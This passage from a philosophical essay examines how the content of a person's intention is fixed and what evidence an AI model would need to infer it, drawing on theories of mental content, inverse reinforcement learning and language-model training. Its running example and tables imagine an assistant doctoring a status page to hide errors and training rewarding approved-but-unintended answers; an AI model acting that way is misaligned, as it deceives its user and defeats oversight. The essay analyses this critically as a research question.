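| he opens the fridge | the fridge is where he is going |
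| he eats | the fridge contains something edible |
| he absorbs nutrients | the fridge contains something nourishing |
| he stays healthy enough to have children | the fridge contains something that will keep him healthy |

An indeterminate desire makes the belief indeterminate too. In 1998 Papineau tried to prevent this by appealing to specific functions, as he also does in the frog's case. Absorbing nutrients is not the desire's specific function, because the stomach and gut do the digesting, and having children is not its specific function either.

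Schulte (2019), in *Naturalizing the content of desire*, argues that the standard approach, which identifies a desire's content with a particular effect it has the function of producing, is deeply problematic. He thinks most naturalists simply assume that some version of it will turn out to be correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites his discussion in describing it as controversial whether specific functions remove the indeterminacy. Schulte offers an alternative account, which he claims gives desires plausible and determinate contents and avoids the main problem with the standard one. Even if his account works for a desire such as hunger, it would remain open how far it extends, since people intend many things that have no close counterpart among their bodily needs.

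Specific functions also work badly for the manager's intention, because other agents do most of the work. The assistant finds the fault, the servers answer the requests, and the warehouse packs the shoes. If we exclude everything that something else does, the intention's function is only to send a message. If we include the assistant's repair, we need a reason not to include packing the shoes as well.

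Papineau also held in 1998 that mental states have definite contents only where beliefs and desires interlock, so animals without both are too simple to have them. Bergman finds this requirement too strict, since a true belief doesn't ensure the satisfaction of every desire it might combine with. He adds that the proposal needs desires to have determinate contents on independent grounds, and cites Schulte for reasons to doubt that Papineau has shown that they do.

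Another complication is that people never act on a single belief. The hungry man also has to be right about where his fridge is. Papineau responds by giving truth conditions to sets of beliefs and then comparing the sets. Suppose that one set guarantees success if the fridge has food in it and is in the kitchen, and another guarantees it if the fridge has food in it and is in the garage. The belief that the sets share is the one about food. Even so, true beliefs don't strictly guarantee the man's success, because it also depends on conditions such as gravity, about which he may have no beliefs.

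### Millikan's levels of purpose

According to Millikan, a directive representation is about the result it has the function of causing its consumers to produce. The honeybee's dance is both descriptive and directive, since it represents where the nectar is and directs the watching bees to fly there.

Millikan holds that people have several kinds of purposes. Some come from natural selection, some from trial and error, and some are consciously represented. She counts all of these as the person's own, and they can conflict. A man putting in a contact lens has to overcome his blink reflex, whose purpose is to protect his eye. A dieter may intend to skip dessert although her taste for sugar has the biological purpose of getting her to eat it. An assistant that looked for the purposes with the longest evolutionary history would order the dessert, against the dieter's intention.

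Millikan's theory helps answer a standard objection to Papineau. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, critics point out that people can desire to commit suicide, though doing so has never been rewarding or increased anyone's fitness. Millikan can separate the purpose of a general ability to form and carry out intentions from the purpose of a particular intention. The ability may have helped our ancestors because they usually intended useful things, but a particular intention it produces can still have a purpose that harms the person who has it.

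But we then need to know how a particular intention gets a purpose of its own. Saying that its purpose is to bring about whatever it represents would not help, because we are trying to explain what it represents.

### Shea and Ward on states that direct action

Shea distinguishes the two kinds of representation by how they help explain a system's success. A state has directive content if its causing some condition helps explain how the system performs its functions. It has descriptive content if the explanation depends on the condition holding when the state occurs, whether or not the state caused it. When you decide to raise your right arm, the motor command that raises it also reaches the systems that control your balance, which tense your leg muscles before the arm moves. The command is directive because it raises the arm, and descriptive because the balance systems rely on it as a sign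 that the arm is about to rise.

On Shea's account, a system can also have one state for an end and another for the means. For example, the state that directs an animal to get sugar may be separate from the state that directs its hand to a particular place. This helps explain why human intentions may be more determinate than the frog's state. The frog has one state for the whole chain from speck to meal, whereas the manager has one state that controls her typing and another that gave her a reason to type, and these can have different contents. But this distinguishes only as many contents as she has states. If nothing in her thinking has ever treated "no requests fail" differently from "customers are served", she may have just one state for both.

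Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, asks what makes a directive state a representation. A heartbeat reliably distributes oxygen around the body but doesn't represent a command to do so, and Ward calls such states triggers. She argues that a directive state is a representation only if it can bring about an outcome without depending on any particular behaviour. Such a state helps to explain how a system reaches the same outcome when conditions vary.

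The manager's intention easily meets this condition. If the assistant were unavailable, she would phone an engineer, and if no engineer answered, she might restart the servers herself. Her behaviour would change but the outcome she was working towards would not, so she doesn't just intend to send a message. Ward distinguishes what makes a state a representation from what gives it its content, and her condition addresses only the first. A repair by the assistant, the engineer or the manager would ordinarily produce all four candidate outcomes together.

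Asking when the manager would stop gives her intention a definite content only if the belief that makes her stop has one. Some theorists think that a directive state should stop guiding behaviour once the system detects that its condition holds, and Millikan uses this to identify purely directive representations. The manager usually stops when she sees a zero, but only because she takes it to show that the errors are gone. If she thought that the log had failed, she would carry on.

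### Intentions that nobody has had before

Our ancestors had no status pages, so natural selection never favoured anyone for wanting one to show zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of John, who wants to bury his broken iPhone 12 under a magnolia tree. He has never done this, and presumably neither has anyone else, so it is hard to see how his desire could have the function of getting the phone buried there.

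The entry also lists desires that can't contribute to their own satisfaction, such as a desire for sunny weather or to change the past. These are less of a problem for a theory of intention, because a person normally intends only what she thinks she can help bring about, but novelty remains a problem for theories of both desire and intention.

Millikan's answer relies on derived functions, such as the function of a bee's dance at an angle no bee has used before. Similarly, an octopus has a mechanism whose function is to camouflage it by producing patterns on its skin. On a seabed unlike any an octopus has met before, the pattern it produces has the function of hiding it there. A general mechanism for making and carrying out plans might give new intentions their functions in the same way.

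However, the octopus's pattern has a function that depends on a seabed that is already there when the octopus produces it. When the manager forms her intention, the outcome she intends doesn't exist yet, and it could be any of several possible outcomes. To say which of them her intention has the function of producing, we need a rule that pairs intentions with outcomes. The bees' rule pairs angles with directions, and the success of earlier flights established it. A similar rule for human intentions would have to cover intentions as different as burying a phone and repairing a shop, so it would presumably work by assigning something to each part of an intention.

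Other theorists treat learning as a kind of selection, in which a person keeps the habits that have been rewarded. This account fits the manager better than John, because she has dealt with errors many times and some of her responses have worked. It can't explain an intention that someone forms and carries out once. It also doesn't easily explain a woman's intention that her niece inherit her house, since the woman won't be alive to find the outcome rewarding.

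Composition is the most promising answer for such cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests it on Papineau's behalf, because he gives a similar answer about beliefs. Once some basic beliefs and desires have contents, the concepts in them acquire contents too, and a person can combine those concepts in new ways. John needs only a history that gives contents to his concepts of phones, burial and magnolias, not a history of burying phones under magnolias. The entry adds that the idea would have to be worked out in detail before it was fully convincing.

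Composition passes on whatever indeterminacy the concepts already have. Suppose the manager has a concept SERVED, and whenever she has used it, the customers both received an answer from the shop's servers and got what they came for. SERVED could mean that a customer received an answer or that a customer got what they came for. Both meanings give all her earlier thoughts the same truth values, but only the first applies to a customer who receives a blank page marked as a success. When she forms the new intention that customers are served, composition explains how the parts yield a content for the whole, but not which of the two meanings SERVED has.

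### Bergman on many sources and many uses

Bergman thinks human beliefs avoid the frog's indeterminacy because they are involved in a great deal of inference. A belief can come from many kinds of evidence, and a person can use it in many ways. He argues that the variety of sources excludes low contents and the variety of uses excludes contents that are too high or too specific.

To illustrate the first half, he imagines a frog that learns to associate the pop of an airgun with the unpleasant feeling of swallowing a pellet. After a pop, it no longer goes into the state R when something small and dark moves past. If R meant "small dark moving thing", learning would have made the frog worse at representing, because it would now fail to represent things that were there. Bergman finds it more natural to say that R was about flies or food all along, and that the frog has become better at recognising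 them. He acknowledges that this version of Dretske's argument from changing cues is open to the same objection, that the content might have changed.

An animal might recognise flies by sight, sound or smell, and use a single state for several purposes.

| What the animal does | What must be true for this to work |
|---|---|
| Eats the thing it has detected | it is a fly and isn't poisonous |
| Follows it to rotting fruit | it is a fly, poisonous or not |
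| Drives it away from a wound | it is a fly, poisonous or not |

All three uses require a fly, but only eating requires that it not be poisonous, so the state can mean "fly" for every use but can't mean "non-poisonous fly" for every use. On Bergman's view, a belief's content is the condition that normally has to hold for any use of the belief to succeed. He calls the argument somewhat impressionistic and doesn't claim it is conclusive.

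The argument works only when different uses of a representation have different requirements. If the animal merely ate flies in several ways, by snapping, pouncing or digging, every use would require food that was safe to eat, and nothing would rule out the more specific content. So it isn't enough for people to use their beliefs in many ways; those uses must also depend on different features of the situation.

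### Applying the argument to the manager's intention

Bergman leaves aside directive states such as intentions, but we can extend his argument to them by swapping the roles of causes and effects. Just as a belief has many sources and many uses, an intention can be carried out in many ways and can serve many further goals.

The first half applies well to the manager. She could achieve her aim by writing, phoning or restarting the servers, so no single behaviour is what she intends. For the second half, we need a condition that all her ends require. Suppose she has three reasons for dealing with the errors.

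| Her reason | What must happen |
|---|---|
| She wants to sell shoes | customers are served |
| The shop pays a fee for each failed request | no requests fail |
| An auditor will inspect the log | no errors are logged |

No single outcome is enough for all three ends, and none is needed for every end. If browsers retry until each order goes through, the shop sells its shoes but still pays the fees. If someone switches off the log, the auditor sees no errors while customers go without service. If she intended all three outcomes together, one harmless line in the log would mean that her intention had failed, and most people would say she intended less than that.

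The problem remains if she cares only about selling shoes. Her intention then has one use, like the frog's state, and Bergman's argument doesn't rule out contents higher than "customers are served". Applied directly to intentions, the argument excludes contents that are too low but doesn't determine which of the rest is correct.

Bergman's argument is better applied first to beliefs. People apparently use the same concepts in beliefs and intentions, so a concept that gets a definite content from its role in beliefs can keep that content in an intention. The manager has many beliefs about failed requests and many about customers, and they have different sources and uses. When a popular shoe is out of stock, customers go without it although no request has failed. When a request from a search engine's indexing program fails, the engineers may care, but no customer has missed anything. The manager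 reasons separately about failed requests and customers, so Bergman's argument implies that she has two concepts with different contents.

If she formed her intention with the concept of a customer being served, she intends that customers are served. If she used the concept of a failed request, she intends that no requests fail. Which concept she used is a psychological question that may well have an answer even if she can't remember it. This view combines Bergman's account of how concepts get their contents with Fodor's idea that an intention contains particular symbols.

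However, she may have used a broader concept, such as ERROR, whose uses have never distinguished failed requests from customers who go without service. Bergman's argument doesn't give that concept a single content, even in the manager's beliefs. So a person's intentions should be more determinate where she has had to make distinctions. An engineer who has spent years separating server faults from customer complaints may have a definite intention where the manager has an indeterminate one, although both would type the same request.

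### Williams's mixed theory

Williams combines functions with interpretation in *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020). On his account, biological functions fix the contents of perceptions, through which the world affects a person, and of intentions, through which she affects the world. Interpretation then fixes the contents of her beliefs and desires. She has the beliefs and desires that make best sense of her intentions in light of what she has perceived, given the standards of substantive rationality. The meanings of words depend on these states.

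Williams lets the interpreter start from a person's intentions, whereas Lewis hoped to explain intention by belief and desire. An interpreter who knows only how the manager's fingers moved must work out her beliefs, her desires and the description of her action all at once. If functions have already fixed what she saw and what she was trying to do, they rule out many rival interpretations. For example, an interpretation on which she thought the page showed a recipe would no longer fit her evidence.

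With this division of labour, the theory of functions also no longer has to explain how natural selection or learning could give someone a belief about quarks or democracy, which was its hardest task. Interpretation can assign such beliefs as part of the best overall account of the person, so the theory of functions only has to work for perception and intention.

But the disputes about low and high content arise over perception and intention. If functions leave it open whether a perceptual state represents a moving speck or food, they leave the person's evidence open too. If they leave it open whether the manager intends that no requests fail or that customers are served, a different set of desires will make sense of each intention equally well. The interpreter can't use the manager's desires to choose between the intentions without giving up the claim that functions fix intentions first.

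The result also depends on which intentions can get their content from functions. Functions plausibly fix the content of an intention to grasp a cup, because reaching and grasping have long histories of success and failure. An intention to restore service to an online shop's customers is much further from that history, and needs derived functions, learning or composition to give it content. If Williams's first layer includes such intentions, he needs one of those answers, and its gaps remain. If the first layer contains only intentions to make particular movements, functions determine that the manager intended to type her message, but interpretation has to determine what she wanted to achieve by sending it, which brings back the tie that interpretationists accept.

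## What evidence an AI would need to find the intended content

For a realist about content, the manager's intention may be determinate but unknown, like what Caesar ate on the morning he crossed the Rubicon. An assistant could then discover the intention only if the facts that fix it have left traces that the assistant can access.

Interpretationists tie what a person intends more closely to the evidence, though to differing degrees. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that Davidson's interpreter can use only behaviour, whereas Lewis's can also use facts about the brain. If behaviour is the only possible evidence, there is little basis for a difference in intention that no behaviour would ever reveal. On Lewis's version, the best interpretation may depend on facts that no actual observer has.

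Theories of content explain a state's content by what the state correlates with, by how the creature uses it, or by both. Chalmers thinks that correlation explains perception well but abstract concepts such as democracy less well, and that use often leaves contents indeterminate. An observer interpreting the manager's thought of an error would therefore look at both what makes her think of errors and what she then does about them.

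### What the assistant has

Suppose the assistant has the manager's message, her visible behaviour in the shop's systems, any corrections she makes and a record of her past requests. The table shows how this evidence bears on each theory and which of the four candidate contents remain possible under that theory.

| Theory | What fixes the content | Evidence that bears on it | What the assistant has of it | Candidates left standing |
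|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretationism | The best overall account of what she says, does and would do | Her words, choices and reactions to new cases | Some of each | No requests fail; customers are served |
| Fodor | Laws linking the symbols in her mental sentence to things in the world | Which symbols she used, and what would still trigger them if other causes stopped | Her words and corrections, as clues to her symbols | The page shows zero, if she thought the sentence she typed; otherwise no requests fail, or customers are served |
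| Dretske | What her states indicated while learning gave them a job; for desires, what reinforces her behaviour | Her learning history | The part that falls within the record of requests | No requests fail or customers are served, going by what she learned to notice; the page shows zero, going by what reinforces her |
| Millikan | The effects that explain why acting on such intentions has worked | The history of her species and of her own learning | General biology, and how past requests turned out | No requests fail; customers are served |
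| Neander | What selection favoured her perceptual systems for responding to | How those systems evolved and how they work | General biology | No verdict on intentions; by analogy with the frog, the page shows zero |

The same evidence can matter for different reasons under different theories. For an interpretationist, the manager's request to repair the broken log is part of what makes it true that she cares about more than the number. For Fodor, it is a clue to which of her symbols she was using, and for Dretske, it may be a result of the learning that gave her thoughts their content. The assistant's record starts too late to include that learning, because she learned to worry about angry phone calls before the assistant arrived.

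Corrections raise a further difficulty. Suppose the assistant makes the servers send blank pages marked as successes, and she writes back, "That isn't what I meant." If what she would have said on Monday helps to fix what she intended on Monday, her correction is good evidence that she didn't intend merely that no requests fail. On Dretske's theory, however, seeing the blank pages may teach her something, so that her thought of an error covers blank pages from then on but didn't before. The assistant would then have learned what she intends now, but not whether it had fulfilled her earlier intention.

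Words still seem to be the best evidence available. LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that an AI system's goals can't robustly match people's without linguistic communication. Drawing on studies of children, he argues that speech conveys far more about beliefs and desires than gestures or eye movements do. Because sentences combine words in new ways, people can describe their goals as precisely as they like. The manager could write, "I don't mind errors in the log as long as every order goes through," which would count heavily against the reading "no requests fail". But she can draw such a distinction only if she has thought of it. LaCroix makes a good case that words carry information that behaviour lacks, but he doesn't show that what she intended was already settled before she put it into words.

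### Inferring goals from a rational agent

Machine learning researchers study a precise version of this problem, called inverse reinforcement learning. An observer watches someone act and tries to infer a reward function, which scores each action in each situation. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust 2026) surveys this work and its counterpart in economics. Both fields usually assume that people choose rationally given their beliefs, and both find that several reward functions explain the same behaviour.

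A trivial reward function can match a person's behavior exactly. Suppose that in a certain situation the manager writes to the assistant nine times out of ten and otherwise phones an engineer. In the standard model, the probability of an action is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value. If writing has a reward of ln 0.9, about −0.11, and phoning has a reward of ln 0.1, about −2.30, the model predicts exactly how often she does each. But these rewards only restate her habits, and they would predict badly if her circumstances changed.

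Rawat and Rust also count the unknowns in a world with just two situations and two actions. A person's rewards, her beliefs about what each action leads to and the weight she gives to the future add up to eleven unknown numbers. Complete knowledge of her behaviour provides only two, the probability of one of the actions in each situation.

An observer can make progress by assuming some of what a person believes or wants and inferring the rest. Rawat and Rust describe a study in which researchers inferred what professional tennis players believed about their own serves by assuming that each player wanted to win the game. The researchers faced Davidson's circle between belief and meaning, with desire in place of meaning, and they escaped it as he did, by holding one side constant.

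Observing a person in different circumstances also helps. According to Rawat and Rust, Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that an observer can recover a rational agent's rewards, up to a constant, by watching the agent in two environments that work in sufficiently different ways. The broken log was such a change, because the number on the page no longer matched the state of the shop. To tell whether the manager means failed requests or customers who go without service, the assistant would have to see her choose when she knew that one had occurred without the other.

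### When the person may be irrational

People also make mistakes, and their intentions are harder to infer if an observer doesn't know which of their actions are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns her rewards into choices and includes all her biases and shortcuts. Her policy π is what she would do in every situation. A planner and a reward function explain her behaviour if p(R) = π.

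Suppose that on a Friday an engineer offers either to repair the fault by Monday or to make customers' browsers retry failed requests starting that day. The manager approves the retries. At least four explanations fit her choice.

| Explanation | Reward for the repair | Reward for the retries | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants customers served and chooses well | 0 | 1 | Takes the higher reward |
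| She wants no requests to fail but overrates quick fixes | 1 | 0 | Adds 2 to the quicker option, then takes the higher total |
| She wants customers to go without and always chooses badly | 0 | −1 | Takes the lower reward |
| She wants nothing | 0 | 0 | Approves the retries whatever the rewards |

A planner that ignores rewards would have her approve the retries even if we assigned her a strong desire for the repair. Armstrong and Mindermann use such a planner to prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. Watching her for longer doesn't help, because they already assume that the observer knows her entire policy. Her words don't help either, if her policy includes what she would say.

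When theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any planner and reward that explain the manager's behaviour can also be used to compute it. A few more lines of code then turn that behaviour into a degenerate explanation, in which she wants nothing and simply behaves that way. This explanation is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest one. The same is true of the explanation in which she is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does in every situation.

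Reversing an explanation also adds very little complexity. If we change the sign of every reward we attribute to a woman and give her a planner that changes the signs back before choosing, her predicted behaviour stays the same. A preference for simple explanations therefore can't reliably show whether she wants customers served or wants the opposite and systematically acts against that desire.

The sensible explanation, by contrast, has to include a great deal about human error. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would have to include the strength of every such bias. They conjecture that the sensible explanation is probably much longer than the degenerate ones.

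The case for the conjecture has a gap. It shows that the sensible explanation is complicated, but human behaviour is complicated too. If people behave as they do because they have certain goals and biases, describing those goals and biases may be the shortest way to describe the behaviour. The degenerate explanations would then be slightly longer, since one would have to compute the behaviour from the sensible explanation before building them. The argument may also apply too widely. A physicist could "explain" every event with a law that merely lists those events, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics.

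This reply weakens the result but doesn't remove the difficulty. The shortest program that reproduces the manager's behaviour may describe neurons and contain no part that corresponds to her goals. An observer would then need another principle to tell which features of the program corresponded to her goals and which to her mistakes.

### What each side makes of the result

A realist can accept the whole result, because it depends only on what the manager would do. Fodor would look for the mental sentence behind her approval of the retries, and Dretske would ask how she came to approve such things. Since these facts lie outside her policy, two managers could, like Ana and Bea, make all the same choices and still intend different things. The realist concludes that there is a fact about what each manager intends, but that behaviour is poor evidence of it. The realist must then explain how anyone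 could get better evidence.

An interpretationist would not count two of the four explanations as interpretations. Lewis's Rationalization principle excludes the one on which the woman wants nothing, since it gives her no reasons for what she does, and Charity excludes the one on which she wants her customers to go without. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly think an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They infer that people already share such assumptions, because people often agree about one another's goals.

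Interpretationists and realists disagree about what would make these assumptions correct. Lewis thinks they are part of what it is to have beliefs and desires, so there is no further fact that could make them false. A realist treats them as useful generalisations about human beings, which could be false of some particular person. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment that gives interpretationists a reason to worry. People disagreed about which choice in a puzzle about gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If the best interpretation depends on standards that vary like this, what a person intends may vary too.

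The principle of charity doesn't settle which of the two sensible explanations of the manager's approval is right, because it is ordinary for a person to want no requests to fail and also to overrate quick fixes. Other evidence might settle it. If the assistant saw her turn down quick fixes in ten decisions where no customers were waiting, it would have some reason to think that she approved the retries for the customers' sake. This inference assumes that her planner works much the same way each time. The assumption is reasonable, but her behaviour alone doesn't establish it.

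### Later work on imperfect models of people

In more recent work, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study how much harm a slightly wrong model of the planner does. They think observers will never realistically eliminate ambiguity about someone's goals, except perhaps in very narrow domains, so they work out exactly which reward functions each common model of behaviour leaves open, and how far a person can depart from the model before the inference fails. They also report an experimental study by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors about rewards, and better models to smaller ones. So an assistant may improve its guesses by learning more about how people err, even if it can never derive their goals from behaviour without assumptions.

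Many people would take £100 today over £110 tomorrow, but £110 in 31 days over £100 in 30. These choices can't both be explained if a person discounts the future by the same fraction for each day of delay, as most methods for inferring rewards from behaviour assume. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that when people discount in such ways, their behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough about their rewards to identify the best course of action for them.

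The method works well when its assumptions are safe. Rawat and Rust describe a model that Google researchers fitted to 110 million trips in Google Maps, which improved the quality of suggested routes by 16 to 24 per cent. We don't need a theory of content to assume that drivers want to reach their destinations. The manager's case is harder because either of the two remaining candidates would be a safe assumption about a manager.

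### Whether brain data would help

Brain data could provide some of the evidence that behaviour leaves out. It might show, for example, whether the manager used the same concept when she worried about failed requests as when she worried about customers. The usual tool is a classifier, a program that learns to sort patterns of brain activity. Researchers record someone's brain activity while they look at pictures, then train the classifier to tell from the recordings which pictures contained cats. If it does well on new recordings, the activity carries information about cats.

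That doesn't show that the activity represents cats. A good classifier could probably tell from the manager's retina alone whether the page shows a 0 or a 3, because the two digits form different patterns of light. Few people would conclude that cells in her retina represent the number of errors in the shop. The brain, like Dretske's gauges and tracks, is full of information, and a classifier can find it whether or not the brain uses it.

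Chalmers discusses the same objection to classifiers in research on artificial neural networks, where researchers can also change a network's internal activity. In one experiment, they trained a network to play the board game Othello and used classifiers to read the position of the pieces from its internal activity. When they changed the activity for a black piece on one square to that for a white piece, the network made moves suited to a white piece there. This is better evidence of representation because it shows that the network uses the information it carries. A comparable test on the manager would be to change the activity in her brain and see whether her plans changed to match.

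Even a successful intervention might not distinguish between the two remaining candidates. Suppose researchers record the manager's brain on 200 occasions, and on each one either requests fail and customers go without service, or neither happens. A classifier could be right every time without showing which of the two the activity was about. The researchers would also need occasions on which only one happens, as when a popular shoe sells out. If the activity then depended on whether customers were served, that would favour "customers are served". If the activity appeared on only some of these occasions, it might not settle the content any better than the manager's behaviour does.

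Devices that decode speech or movement from the brain face a related limit. To train one, researchers typically ask a person to attempt a particular word or movement, so they know the right answer in advance. Such a device could at best recover the message that the manager is about to type, which the assistant will receive anyway. Decoding the goal behind the message would be more informative, but researchers would need training examples in which they already knew the goal.

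Brain data would also be more useful on some theories than on others. It bears directly on Fodor's question of which symbols she used, and Lewis's interpreter would take it into account. But a scan can't reveal the history that Dretske and Millikan rely on, just as a scan of Swampman's brain wouldn't reveal that he had no past.

### How to test a model's guesses about intent

Researchers who test whether language models can infer what users want without being told also need correct answers to score the models against. The obvious method is to show a model an ambiguous request, have it choose between the possible contents, and compare its choice with what the user says when asked. But a user who had no definite intention will still give an answer if the researchers insist on one.

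Suppose that 100 managers send the same request, and that 60 definitely intend one of the two remaining candidates. The other 40 have no settled intention and answer at random when asked. A model with complete information about all of them would match the 60 and, on average, 20 of the others, so it would score about 80 per cent. Its errors would come from the random answers, not from missing information.

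Researchers could look for this by asking each manager twice, in different words and far enough apart that she doesn't remember her first answer. The 60 would give the same answer both times, and so would about half of the 40, which again gives 80 per cent. In general, if a proportion *s* of people have a settled intention, the rate of self-agreement is *s* + (1 − *s*)/2, which is also the highest expected score for any model. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's reports of their own values change with the order of the questions, so self-agreement may well fall short of 100 per cent.

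A realist would say that the 40 managers may still have a definite intention and be bad at reporting it, since on her view people can be wrong or uncertain about the contents of their own thoughts. She could also say that some of the 60 are consistently mistaken. To show this, she would need evidence about their symbols or their histories that didn't depend on their answers, and an assistant with only their messages could not supply it.

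## Whether an AI's own states could be about a person's intention

An assistant could have all the evidence it needs about the manager and still have no internal state that is about her intention. Its states might instead be about the words she typed, or about how she will react to the result. If the assistant is a language model, a neural network trained to produce text, then each piece of text it processes produces patterns of numbers inside it called activations, which are its counterpart to brain states. Fodor, Dretske and Millikan asked what makes a brain state about one thing and not another, and we can ask the same about activations.

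A state about a person's intention is different from a state with the same content as that intention. Suppose a shop manager intends that customers are served, and her AI assistant has the goal that customers are served. If she then decided to close the shop for a week, the assistant's goal would stay the same. To track her intention, the assistant needs a descriptive state meaning that she intends a particular thing, and that state has to change when she changes her mind.

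### Four things the state could be about

Suppose the assistant considers several actions and carries out whichever one puts it into a certain state, G. G plays the role that state R played in the frog. G could mean that the action fits the manager's words, that she will approve of the result, that the action does what she intends, or that it is good for her. Suppose also that she definitely intends customers to be served, and that she usually judges the assistant's work by looking at the status page.

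| What the assistant does | Fits her words | She approves | Does what she intends | Good for her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the fault | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Doctors the page, and she finds out | yes | no | no | no |
| Doctors the page, and she never finds out | yes | yes | no | no |
| Makes browsers retry, while the page shows 40 errors | no | no | yes | yes |
| Repairs the fault when a pricing mistake means that every sale loses money | yes | yes | yes | no |

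G faces the distal-content problem because the manager's intention affects the assistant only through her words, much as the fly affects the frog's brain only through light on the retina. It also faces the disjunction problem because a repair and an undetected doctored page might both trigger it. We then need a reason to say that G means "this does what she intends", so that doctoring the page is a mistake, rather than "this does what she intends or will look as if it does".

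In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) proposes that a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can use that information, using it enables the system to behave robustly in ways related to the feature, and the state helps cause that behaviour. A map of Toronto represents the streets because people use it to find their way. It also carries information about the ink available at the printer's, but it doesn't represent the ink, because people's behaviour with the map has nothing to do with ink.

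These conditions don't separate intention from approval. If G carries information about both, and the assistant's behaviour is reliably related to both, G probably meets the conditions for each. The conditions also don't require the behaviour to succeed, since a person who always reads the map with north and south reversed is still using the map. So an assistant that reliably did the opposite of what the manager intended could still have a state about her intention. Yetman doesn't take a position on what language models represent.

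### Whether training gives a state a function

Companies usually train a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make the correct token more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, reviewers compare the model's answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to score higher on the reward model.

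Natural selection works on many organisms, while training mostly adjusts a single network. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, think models more clearly undergo something like learning than selection. But on Shea's theory, learning from feedback can give a state a function without natural selection. They therefore think the more important question is whether the functions that training confers concern the world or only text.

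According to *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod 2024), Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that a language model's states are only about text, because predicting missing words is about relations between words. Butlin has since changed his position. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that a language model's immediate function is to predict tokens, but they think feedback can give it a further one. Reviewers often rate answers partly for honesty, so the model scores higher when its answers match the facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this gives the model the function of producing true statements, so it misrepresents something when it produces a false one.

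They also think a model's lack of contact with the world isn't an obstacle. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have learned about it from others. A language model likewise learns from text by people who have dealt with the things they describe. Giving a model images or a robot body doesn't solve the problem by itself. In one robot system they discuss, a language model broke instructions into steps, but nobody adjusted the model based on whether the robot carried out the steps successfully.

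In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, Cojocariu (2026) accepts that the relevant question is how representations connect to the world, but holds that the problem remains unsolved. Grindrod thinks it would be odd if feedback determined whether a language model's states have content, since pre-training accounts for most of what these models can do. But a small part of a system's history can matter a great deal to its function. Even if a state first formed in pre-training, feedback could give it a function if the network kept the state because of that feedback.

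### What the ratings reward

Iwan Williams's *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) makes a similar distinction between the two kinds of training. (He is not the Williams who proposed the mixed theory of intentions and beliefs.) Suppose that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and few people have heard. "Warsaw" is still the right answer to a question about Poland's capital if a model's task is to produce the likeliest next word, but it is wrong if the task is to answer truthfully. He argues that pre-training supports the first description of the task, because the algorithm would reinforce a false continuation if it were the likeliest one. Feedback supports the second, because reviewers reject answers for being false.

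The same problem arises with feedback, because the algorithm reinforces a false answer that convinces the reviewer just as it would a true one.

| | Reviewer approves | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Answer does what the request's author intended | 900 | 10 |
| Answer doesn't do what the author intended | 60 | 30 |

A state that followed the reviewers' approval would match the rating every time, while one that followed the authors' intentions would match it 930 times out of 1,000. In the other 70 cases, training favours approval over intention. Reviewers may usually approve of an answer *because* it does what the author intended, in which case intentions help explain which answers training reinforced. But so do approval and the reward model's score, which is the last link before the algorithm adjusts the network. Every step contributes, as with the antelope's haemoglobin.

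The theories of Neander and Millikan don't seem to favour intention either. Neander bases content on what a system can respond to, and the assistant responds most directly to the words. Millikan bases content on what made using the state successful. For the frog this was food, and for a trained model the counterpart is a high rating. Her theory therefore seems to make the assistant's state about approval, or even about the reward model's score, with the manager's intention somewhere between that and the words.

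Dretske's theory has trouble here because it requires perfect indication during learning. If reviewers sometimes approve of answers that nobody intended, training probably couldn't have given G the function of indicating what people intended. Fodor would ignore the training and ask whether doctored pages trigger G only because real repairs do. There would be reason to say that G is about what the manager intends if it stopped responding to doctored pages once the assistant could tell them from repairs, and that it is about her approval if it still responded to them, but only when she wouldn't find out.

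Companies could reward results instead of ratings. Coelho Mollo and Millière note in a later blog post that language models have become more capable and are more often part of systems that use tools. Suppose a company rewarded the assistant whenever a test order went through. The reward would then depend on neither approval nor anyone's intention. A state reinforced this way might be about orders, and it would stay the same when a manager wanted something else. For G to be about intentions, the training would have to include people who made similar requests but wanted different things, and reward the assistant for distinguishing what they wanted.

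Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model may also acquire a function temporarily from examples in its prompt. If the manager described three earlier repairs in her message and said which ones had done what she wanted, the examples might set a standard for that conversation. But the assistant would still have to work out from the examples whether the standard was her intention or her approval.

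### What the assistant's words mean

Grindrod thinks theories of mental content are the wrong theories for deciding whether a language model's *words* mean anything. On Millikan's account of language, people keep using a word or a type of sentence because doing so benefits both speakers and hearers. The function of declarative sentences, for example, is to give hearers beliefs, and the function of imperatives is to get hearers to comply. A particular use has its function because of this history, not because of what the speaker has in mind.

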